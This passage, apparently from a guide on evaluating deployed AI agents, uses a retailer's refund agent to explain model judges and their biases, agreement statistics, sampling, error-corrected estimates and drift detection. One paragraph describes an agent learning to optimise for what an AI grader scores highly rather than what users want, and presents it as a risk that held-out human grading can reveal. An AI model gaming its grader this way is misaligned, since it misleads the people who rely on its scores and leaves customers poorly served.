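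With so few answers, the true share for human checking could plausibly be between 57% and 86%, even if the respondents were a random sample. The paper's abstract says that 74% of agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show which one was the main one. The category also includes both experts who grade outputs and engineers who approve an agent's recommendation before carrying it out. A company could rely on such approvals without ever calculating how often its agent is right.

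Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Of the other five teams, one built its set from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted material such as logs and support tickets. Some teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label data. In one insurance case, feedback came only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. The retailer can build tests more easily, because it can use last year's refund cases and look up the price paid in each.

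Short runs are more practical for people to check. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five (60 people answered this question). The coat refund, with four model calls and three tool calls, is about that length. Few people could check a coding agent's 200 model calls as carefully.

All the interviewed teams that used model judges also used human review. The judge gave each output a confidence score. Low-confidence outputs went to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is essential because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. The $90 refund, with its clean trace and polite message, could easily get a high score. If the retailer's judge marked 3% of runs as low-confidence and employees checked those plus 1% of the rest, they would review about 7,900 cases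 a month, which would take about 660 hours.

Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts and advertised the survey through Berkeley courses, industry events and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The researchers set out to study successful deployments, so companies that had abandoned their agents are largely missing. The data come from April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Agents have since become able to work alone for much longer, so the figures on steps are probably more outdated than the rest. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

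### Where model judges go wrong

When a judge compares two texts, its preference can depend on which one comes first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a judge gives the new version of the refund agent a 62% chance of being better than the old one when the new version comes first, but 37% when it comes second. The average is 49.5%, so the judge has no real preference, but a developer who tried only the first order would conclude that the new version was better. Averaging both orders removes this bias, but it doesn't fix a judge's other errors. In *TASTE*, the models with the largest swings tended to agree least with the experts, even after averaging.

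Judges can mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one. The retailer can test for this by adding a polite paragraph with no new information to each of 50 messages that people have already graded. If the judge's scores go up, it is rewarding length. Narrow questions, such as whether the message states the amount, are less affected by length than an overall mark for quality.

**Self-preference** means that a judge favours text from its own model or a closely related one. A high score for a related agent does not prove self-preference, because that agent may be better. To test for it, the retailer should have two judges from different suppliers grade runs that people have already graded, and check whether each judge wrongly passes more failed runs from the agent related to it.

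**Leniency.** Some judges pass nearly everything, and changing their instructions can make them much stricter. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognized all the strong proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the weak ones but only 74.4% of the strong ones. This is an old open model, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, the retailer should store the judge's exact instructions with every score, or it might mistake the effect of a new prompt for a change in the agent.

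**A judge can give too much weight to the request.** In *TASTE*, models graded proposals that answered research questions. They focused on how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A judge of refunds might similarly favour runs that give customers what they ask for, though nobody has tested this. The retailer could check by having the judge grade runs in which the agent correctly refused a refund.

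An agent can also learn to pursue what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wants something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. That is one commentator's impression, but the risk doesn't depend on a particular model. If developers keep rewriting the refund agent's instructions to raise the judge's score, the agent's messages may score well but annoy customers. A set of human-graded cases that the developers never use for tuning would reveal this.

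### How well models judge open-ended work

*TASTE* is useful evidence because it covers work with no answer key. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals for 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They scored alone first, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

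Models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, scoring 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum. Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people to estimate that other experienced researchers would score 77%. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. This suggests a systematic error, probably the excessive weight on the question, more than a general inability to judge.

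Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on *TASTE*, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

These results have little bearing on whether a model judge can check a refund, because the correct amount for the coat is $72 regardless of taste, and the judge can calculate it from the order and the policy. They are more relevant if the retailer has an agent write a monthly analysis of why customers return coats and asks a judge which of two drafts is better. The judge's choice may then be little better than chance, even if the judge explains it well.

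Experts can also be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. The researchers had 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that this kind of test gave people or models enough resources to form a considered opinion. Companies should therefore use a measured result where one exists. For example, the retailer can compare two reminders to return a parcel by sending each to 1,000 customers and counting the returns.

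*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is the closest comparison for ordinary office work. It tested six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. The study measured how well models do the work rather than how well they judge it, but both studies suggest that a model's rank on general benchmarks poorly predicts how well it will do a specific job, so the retailer has to test its judge on the retailer's own cases.

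### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge, the retailer has employees grade a set of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their grades with those verdicts. Suppose that out of 100 runs, the employees pass 90, the judge passes 90, and both pass 82.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| People fail | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

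They agree on 84 runs, which sounds good. But two graders who each passed 90% of runs at random would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A judge that passed every run without reading it would agree with the employees on 90 of the 100 runs, six more than this judge, but its kappa would be 0.

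Kappa has no universal pass mark. Pan and colleagues reported 0.636 for three people who sorted survey answers by industry, and noted that researchers commonly call this substantial agreement. A better standard is how well the retailer's employees agree with one another. If two experienced employees reach only 0.6 on the same runs, requiring 0.8 from the judge makes little sense.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. A judge that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly fails 5% of good ones has a kappa of 0.75 if half of the test runs are bad, but only about 0.22 if 1% are bad, as with the retailer's live cases. The retailer should therefore always report the two error rates alongside kappa. It also needs them to correct the judge's totals. The judge in the table misses 8 of the 10 bad runs and wrongly fails 8 of the 90 good ones, so it isn't fit to grade refunds without supervision.

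The judge caught 2 of 10 bad runs, but with so few, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. If one run in a hundred is bad, employees would have to grade about 10,000 random runs to find 100 bad ones, which would take over 800 hours. It is much quicker to collect known failures from staff corrections, complaints and planted errors, and mix them with good runs, but the catch rate then applies only to those kinds of failure. Few complaints will be about overpayments, so the retailer should plant some overpayment errors.

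The check should cover each question in the rubric separately. A single figure for the whole rubric could hide that a judge is excellent at noticing when a message lacks a date but useless at deciding whether a claim is valid. The retailer also needs to repeat the check whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

### When experts disagree

People often disagree with each other, but comparing a judge with them assumes that they agree. In *TASTE*, researchers who scored proposals alone agreed with others' preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. The most common was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work (23%), followed by different views of what matters most (21%). In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal.

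After the discussion, agreement with researchers who had not taken part was 49% across all levels of confidence, slightly lower than before. It reached 68% only for judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. The comparison with outsiders matters because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

The retailer can copy most of this procedure. Two employees grade a case separately, record how confident they are, discuss any difference and then grade it again, and the retailer keeps both sets of grades. The next step depends on why they differed. If one of them overlooked the discount line, the second grading resolves the difference. If they disagree about whether the seam tore or somebody cut it, the answer may be "cannot tell". If they disagree about whether "damaged" includes a stain that washes out, the policy is unclear,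 and the head of customer service should decide and add the example to the rubric. Until then, it would be unfair to count either decision as the agent's error.

Some disagreements will remain. Dropping those cases from the test set makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. When Baig and colleagues required a gap of at least two points between proposals for the same question, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, but only 18 of 58 pairs were left. If the retailer drops 30 disputed cases out of 200 and its judge gets 95% of the rest right, the 95% applies only to the 170 undisputed cases. The retailer should report the 30 dropped cases alongside that figure and keep sending such cases to people.

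## How can the quality of all outputs be estimated from a sample?

Once the retailer can grade one run, it can grade a few hundred and estimate how the rest of the month's 200,000 turned out. Before drawing a sample, it has to decide what to estimate, such as the share of correct runs, the money lost to errors, or the rate of a rare and serious failure like paying the wrong person. These can differ a lot. If 10% of runs have a fault, but the usual fault is a message without a date, the agent is often wrong but loses little money.

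In this section, a run is correct if it passes every question in the rubric, and we assume 90% of runs are correct. A program can compare every refund with the price paid, so sampling is for questions that a person or a model must judge.

### Random samples and margins of error

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection. The retailer should draw it from the complete list of cases, because runs with missing traces may be worse than the others. If people review $n$ runs and find a share $\hat{p}$ correct, the usual 95% confidence interval is

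$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If 90% of 400 sampled runs are correct, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 87.1% to 92.9%. If the retailer drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews. The total number of cases hardly affects the margin, which would be almost the same for a sample of 400 runs from two million cases.

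The formula breaks down for rare failures. If reviewers find no serious failure in 300 runs, it gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. Instead, the retailer can ask how high the failure rate $r$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample:

$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 1%, or 2,000 serious failures a month. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases approximates this limit. For the 6,000 clean cases the agent needed before it could pay without approval, the limit is about one in 2,000.

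The money lost to errors is harder to estimate than the share of correct runs because a few large errors can make up most of the total. Each run in a sample of 400 stands for 500 runs, so a single refund that is $1,000 too large adds $500,000 to the estimated monthly loss. The estimate is imprecise even when the errors are small and equal. If one run in a hundred overpays by $18, a typical sample of 400 gives an estimated loss of $36,000 with a margin of error of about $35,000. The retailer should use the program to add up overpayments across all runs, and use samples only for losses that the program can't calculate.

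### Sampling some groups more heavily

The month's cases include 10,000 refunds above $200, but a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of them. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose reviewers check 200 large refunds and find 160 correct (80%), then check 200 of the other 190,000 cases and find 181 correct (90.5%).

Pooling the two samples gives 341 correct out of 400, or 85%, which is too low because large refunds make up half of the sample but only 5% of the cases. The retailer has to weight each group's result by its share of all cases, $W_h$:

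$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.905 \approx 0.90$$

This plan narrows the margin for large refunds from about 18 points to 5.5, but widens the overall margin from 2.9 points to 3.9 because it leaves fewer reviews for ordinary cases. Stratification is most useful when failures are concentrated. We assumed earlier that 60 of the month's 100 seriously harmful refunds are above $200. A random sample of 400 from all runs has an 18% chance of including at least one of the harmful refunds, while a random sample of 400 large refunds has a 91% chance. But a sample of only large refunds can't detect any of the 40 harmful refunds among the small ones.

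### Why complaints and alarms give the wrong rate

Suppose an agent handles 200,000 cases, 3,000 customers complain, and reviewers find that 1,200 of them are right. The error rate among complaints is 40%, but this is not the error rate across all cases, because customers complain when they suspect an error. Dividing 1,200 by 200,000 gives 0.6%, which is too low if most errors never lead to a complaint, as can happen with overpayments.

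The second figure is still useful as a minimum. *CARE* (2026), which describes a procedure for improving customer-service agents in live use, divides confirmed bad cases by all cases and treats the result as a lower bound on the defect rate. The result is a lower bound only if the confirmed cases really are bad. Incident records also give only a minimum. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyses silent failures in one live agent system, acknowledges that its collection contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

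Reading complaints and flagged runs is a good way to find out what kinds of errors exist, but estimating how often they occur requires a separate sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with a close reading of roughly 100 traces to identify the kinds of errors, and warns that this is too few to give a stable rate for uncommon failures.

To find out what an alarm misses, the retailer has to sample the runs that did not set it off. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, used this method to check an initial filter that had excluded many fault reports as irrelevant. People read three random samples of 200 excluded reports each and found zero, three and one that belonged in the study, so the filter had correctly excluded 99.3% of the 600.

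The same result would worry the retailer, even though it sounds excellent, because the retailer's detector leaves about 198,000 runs unflagged. If reviewers found four wrong payments in a sample of 600 of those runs, the best estimate would be 1,300 missed wrong payments a month, with a 95% upper limit of about 3,000.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A model judge can grade all 200,000 runs, which removes almost all sampling error but leaves the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for those mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

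Let $\theta$ be the true share of good runs. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good runs it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad runs it fails. The judge's passes consist of good runs that it passes correctly and bad runs that it passes by mistake, so the observed pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

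Suppose that in one month the judge passes 86% of runs, and that it passes 95% of good runs and 50% of bad ones. Its specificity, the share of bad runs it fails, is then also 50%, and the true share of good runs is $(0.86 + 0.50 - 1)/(0.50 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.36/0.45 = 80\%$. Raw scores from this judge overstate the quality of a mediocre agent and understate that of a very good one. If 99% of runs were good, the judge would pass only 94.6%, because it would fail more good runs than it would pass bad ones.

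The retailer doesn't know the two error rates exactly, so it must estimate them from runs that people have also graded. This adds uncertainty. With $n$ runs graded by the judge, and $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad runs graded by both, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Suppose people grade 400 random runs and find 320 good and 80 bad. The corrected estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of 6.5 points. If the retailer ignored the judge and used the 400 human grades directly, the margin would be only 3.9 points. Here the correction removes the poor judge's bias, but including its grades doesn't improve the estimate.

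Lee and colleagues calculated that, for an agent that is right 90% of the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both before the corrected estimate beats one from human grades alone. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

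Their tests do support the correction itself. In 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, intervals from raw judge scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistakes cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On the Chatbot Arena data, with six models and 100 random splits, the corrected intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

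### When the judge's error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new runs as on the runs that people graded. Suppose the judge's supplier updates its model, and the judge now fails only 30% of bad runs instead of 50%. The agent hasn't changed and is still right 80% of the time, but the judge's pass rate rises from 86% to 90%. With the old error rates, the formula divides this 4-point rise by 0.45, so the corrected estimate rises by 9 points, from 80% to 89%.

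A judge's error rates can also differ between agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points, but raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was fairly poor at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones and almost useless for Gemma's.

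Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good outputs from bad. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. In biology, this check would have clearly shown the problem. In mathematics, it showed no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically equal. Because the check can miss such errors, the retailer should have people grade runs from each agent version it wants to compare.

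A judge's error rates can also differ between groups of cases. For example, it may recognize wrongly refused claims for late parcels but miss those for torn seams. If claims for torn seams become more common, the judge's overall error rates change even though the judge is the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many model scores with a few human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data and related it to older methods from survey research. It starts with the judge's average over all $N$ runs and subtracts the judge's average error on the $n$ runs that people graded:

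$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's grade and $y$ is the human grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge passes 86% of all runs. In a random sample of 400, the judge passes 348 (87%) and human graders pass 324 (81%). The judge's pass rate in the sample is 6 points too high, so we subtract 6 points from 86% and estimate that 80% of all runs would pass. The human grades alone would have given 81%, but the sample was slightly better than average by the judge's grades.

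A later version, known as PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a factor $\lambda$, which the retailer estimates from the data. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ falls to about zero and only the human grades count. The judge in our example gets a factor of about 0.6. The methods compare as follows when the true rate is 80%:

| Method | Centre of the estimates | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores on 200,000 runs | 86% | 0.15 points |
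| 400 human grades | 80% | 3.9 points |
| Judge's scores, corrected for its error rates | 80% | 6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | 3.6 points |
| The same with a tuned factor | 80% | 3.4 points |

The raw scores have by far the smallest margin and are the only ones that are wrong.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many human labels a judge saves. When the judge grades far more cases than people do, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between its scores and human scores. The paper derives this for differences between two systems, but the same mathematics applies to a single average. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and 0.9 saves 81%. The refund judge's correlation is 0.52, so it saves about 27%.

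Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored, repeatedly hiding most of the human scores. Intervals based only on one AI judge's scores should have contained the true difference between two systems 95% of the time, but did so about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human scores alone. With few labels, however, the usual significance test could raise too many false alarms, so 20 reviews would be too few for the retailer to use this method.

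*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes kept as labels. Across 1,000 random splits, the tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. Intervals from the error-rate correction were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. In some comparisons, intervals from raw scores never contained the true rate.

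Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for a different reason. Prediction-powered inference gives a wrong estimate if the labels come from a period with a different true pass rate. Suppose the retailer's labels come from a month when 90% of runs were good and the judge's pass rate was only half a point too high. If the true rate then falls to 80% and the judge passes 86% of runs, prediction-powered inference subtracts the half point and gives 85.5%. The error-rate correction would still give 80%, provided the judge's error rates stayed the same.

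That condition is doubtful for a refund agent, because a fall in quality often brings new kinds of errors, which the judge may be better or worse at catching. The retailer can avoid most of the dispute by having people grade a fresh random sample each month and using the tuned method. Reviewers must not be allowed to pick the cases they find interesting. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on these methods assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label.

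Whichever method the retailer uses, Fiedler's checklist is a sensible guide to reporting the result. Alongside a score such as 86%, a report should state whether the score is raw or corrected, how many runs people graded, which version of the agent produced those runs, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and what the interval covers.

### Average success and consistency

An agent that is right 90% of the time may have a 90% chance of getting each case right, or it may always get 90% of cases right and always get the other 10% wrong. This difference doesn't affect the month's total of correct refunds, but it matters when several runs must all succeed, for example when a customer returns eight items and the agent handles each in a separate run. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the probability that all eight succeed is $0.9^8$, or 43%.

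The remedy also depends on whether failures are concentrated or random. The retailer could have people handle claims on exchanged goods because the failures were concentrated there, but if failures were random, it would have no such group of claims to reassign.

To measure consistency, the retailer can run each test case $n$ times in a test copy of its systems and count the successes, $c$. Two common measures estimate what would happen in $k$ attempts:

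$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, its average is 83%, its estimated pass@4 is 100% and its estimated pass^4 is 33%. Pass@k suits work where someone can inspect several drafts and pick the best. It doesn't suit a refund agent, which pays the customer on its first attempt.

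*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered each question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

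| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right. Both models still do better than they would if their errors were independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time, but its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

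Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three in its family. This suggests that the retailer should test several wordings of the same complaint, since an agent may handle "the seam is torn" correctly but fail on "the stitching came apart".

These percentages don't apply to refunds. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the test is harder than a random set of easy questions. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers removed those that fewer than three of four people solved. The models also had no tools and answered in a single step.

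Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in agents' overall reliability across 24 months of model releases, though the gains were larger in customer service than in general research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The study predates the newest models in the table above, and its customer-service results cover only 26 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. A wrong answer key can make a reliable agent look unreliable, so the retailer should check its own key first.

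*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them every time, sometimes or never, which is easier to act on than an average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting minimum results before the runs begin, because reviewers may otherwise be tempted to accept a result such as 43% after seeing it.

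Running the same cases repeatedly is no substitute for testing more cases. Fifty cases run eight times each make 400 runs, but if each case gives the same result every time, those runs provide no more information than running each case once. At 90% correct, the margin of error would be 8.3 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for 400 different cases.

### A monthly review budget

The best split between people and a judge depends on what each costs and how often they disagree. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of judged runs that should also go to a person:

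$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{e}{v-e}}$$

$c_g$ and $c_h$ are the costs of a judge's grade and a human grade, $e$ is the average squared difference between the two grades, and $v$ is the variance of the human grades. For pass-or-fail grades, $e$ is the share of runs on which the two grades differ. If $e$ is close to or above $v$, people should grade everything.

Suppose a judge's grade costs one cent and a human grade costs $2.50, which is five minutes at $30 an hour. In our example, the judge's grades differ from human grades on 14% of runs and $v$ is 0.16, so people should also grade 17% of the judged runs. A budget of $1,000 would give a margin of error of 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 if it were all spent on human grades. If the judge's grades differed on only 5% of runs, the same budget would give a margin of 2.4 points. The retailer should improve this judge before relying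 on it to save money.

The paper also shows that people should grade more of the cases where the judge is likely to be wrong, such as blurred photos. Each of these cases then needs a smaller weight in the estimate because it was more likely to be selected.

With 100 hours of staff time a month, the retailer might plan its reviews like this:

| Work | Cases | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a random sample of ordinary cases | 400 | 33 | Together with the large refunds, the overall rate within 2.7 points |
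| Grade a random sample of refunds above $200 | 200 | 17 | The rate for large refunds within 5.5 points |
| Have a second person grade some of the same cases | 120 | 10 | How often employees agree |
| Prepare runs with planted errors for the judge | 120 | 10 | The judge's catch rate for those errors within 9 points |
| Check disputed results from repeated test cases | 60 | 5 | Consistency, and mistakes in the answer key |
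| Read complaints and flagged runs | 300 | 25 | New kinds of errors; not part of the rate |

This costs $3,000 a month, a twelfth of what the coat error would cost if nobody found it. Having the judge grade all 200,000 runs would add $2,000 and narrow the overall margin from 2.7 points to about 2.4, which is worth paying for only if the retailer also uses the scores to find bad runs.

The plan cannot measure the rate of seriously harmful refunds, because the two random samples would contain on average one or two of the month's 100 such refunds, and often none. The retailer instead has to check every run against exact payment rules and treat the number of confirmed cases as a minimum.

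With another 100 hours, reviewers could check 1,200 more ordinary cases and cut the overall margin to about 1.4 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the fault rate the risk review allows. If the limit is 15% of runs and the sample finds faults in 10%, checking more cases won't change the decision. If the limit is 11%, the retailer can't yet tell whether the agent meets it.

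## How can a company tell that an agent is getting worse?

Suppose 90% of runs in the retailer's monthly sample are correct in November and 87% in January. With 400 graded runs in each sample, the difference has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so it may be chance. Even a real drop may not mean the agent got worse, because the score also depends on which cases came in and how they were graded.

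To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of graded runs needed in each period is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09+0.113)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the test's power). Grading 1,770 runs takes almost 150 hours a month. If the retailer graded only 400 runs, it would detect the fall about a quarter of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes only about 200 runs per period.

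A public tracker of Anthropic's Claude Code also has difficulty detecting small changes. It runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the smallest change it can detect is 13.8 points in a day's results, 4.8 in a week's and 2.3 in a month's.

### Why a score can fall

| What changed | Example at the retailer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier updates it | Rerun old cases; compare model names in the traces |
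| The instructions | An engineer shortens the refund rules | Rerun old cases with the previous text |
| A tool or data source | The order system starts listing prices after discount | Compare recent tool results with older ones |
| The mix of cases | Claims for several items become more common after Christmas | Compare quality within each type of claim |
| Customers' behaviour | Customers start pasting in long complaints written by AI | Compare message lengths and attachments |
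| The grader | The judge's supplier updates it, or a new employee grades more strictly | Regrade old runs |

A change in the mix can lower the overall score even if the agent handles every type of claim as well as before:

| Type of claim | November cases | Correct | January cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 160,000 | 94% | 130,000 | 94% |
| Several items | 40,000 | 74% | 70,000 | 74% |
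| All claims | 200,000 | 90% | 200,000 | 87% |

The retailer can split the change in the overall score into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sum_h W_h\,(p'_h - p_h) + \sum_h (W'_h - W_h)\,p'_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of claims of type $h$ in November, $p_h$ is the share of those claims that the agent handled correctly, and the primes mark January's values. The first sum measures changes in quality within each type and is zero. The second measures the change in the mix of types and is −3 points. The retailer still has 6,000 more faulty runs than in November, but going back to an older model would not help. A shift towards easy claims can also keep the overall score at 90% while the agent gets worse at every type.

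The types must be narrow enough to separate easy cases from hard ones, and the length of the task matters a lot. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), seven of nine models always succeeded at a task with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16. These were mostly small or old models, so the numbers are probably too pessimistic for current ones. The experiment measured decline within a run, not over weeks, but a company whose cases are getting longer could confuse the two. The number of items in a claim is a better basis for grouping than the number of steps the agent took, because an agent that is getting worse may take more steps.

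Changes in how customers use an agent can be hard to distinguish from changes in the agent itself. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse, although its main product metrics looked normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI found no single large cause. More sessions were using compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction. Users had also connected more tools. OpenAI also found some faults of its own, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made answers switch language in under 0.25% of sessions. Tibo doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed to the complaints.

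### Four complementary tests

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cases, rerun every week | Changes in the model, instructions or judge | New kinds of claims, changes in live data |
| Fresh sample of real work | Any fault that graders can recognize in current cases | Small falls, unless the sample is large |
| New version run silently beside the old one | Different decisions on current cases | Customers' replies, errors that both versions make |
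| Release to a small share of customers | Real reactions and side effects | Rare failures, slow harm, anything nobody measures |

**A fixed set** keeps the cases the same, so a change in its score can't come from the mix or from customers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring how often two versions choose different outcomes:

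$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

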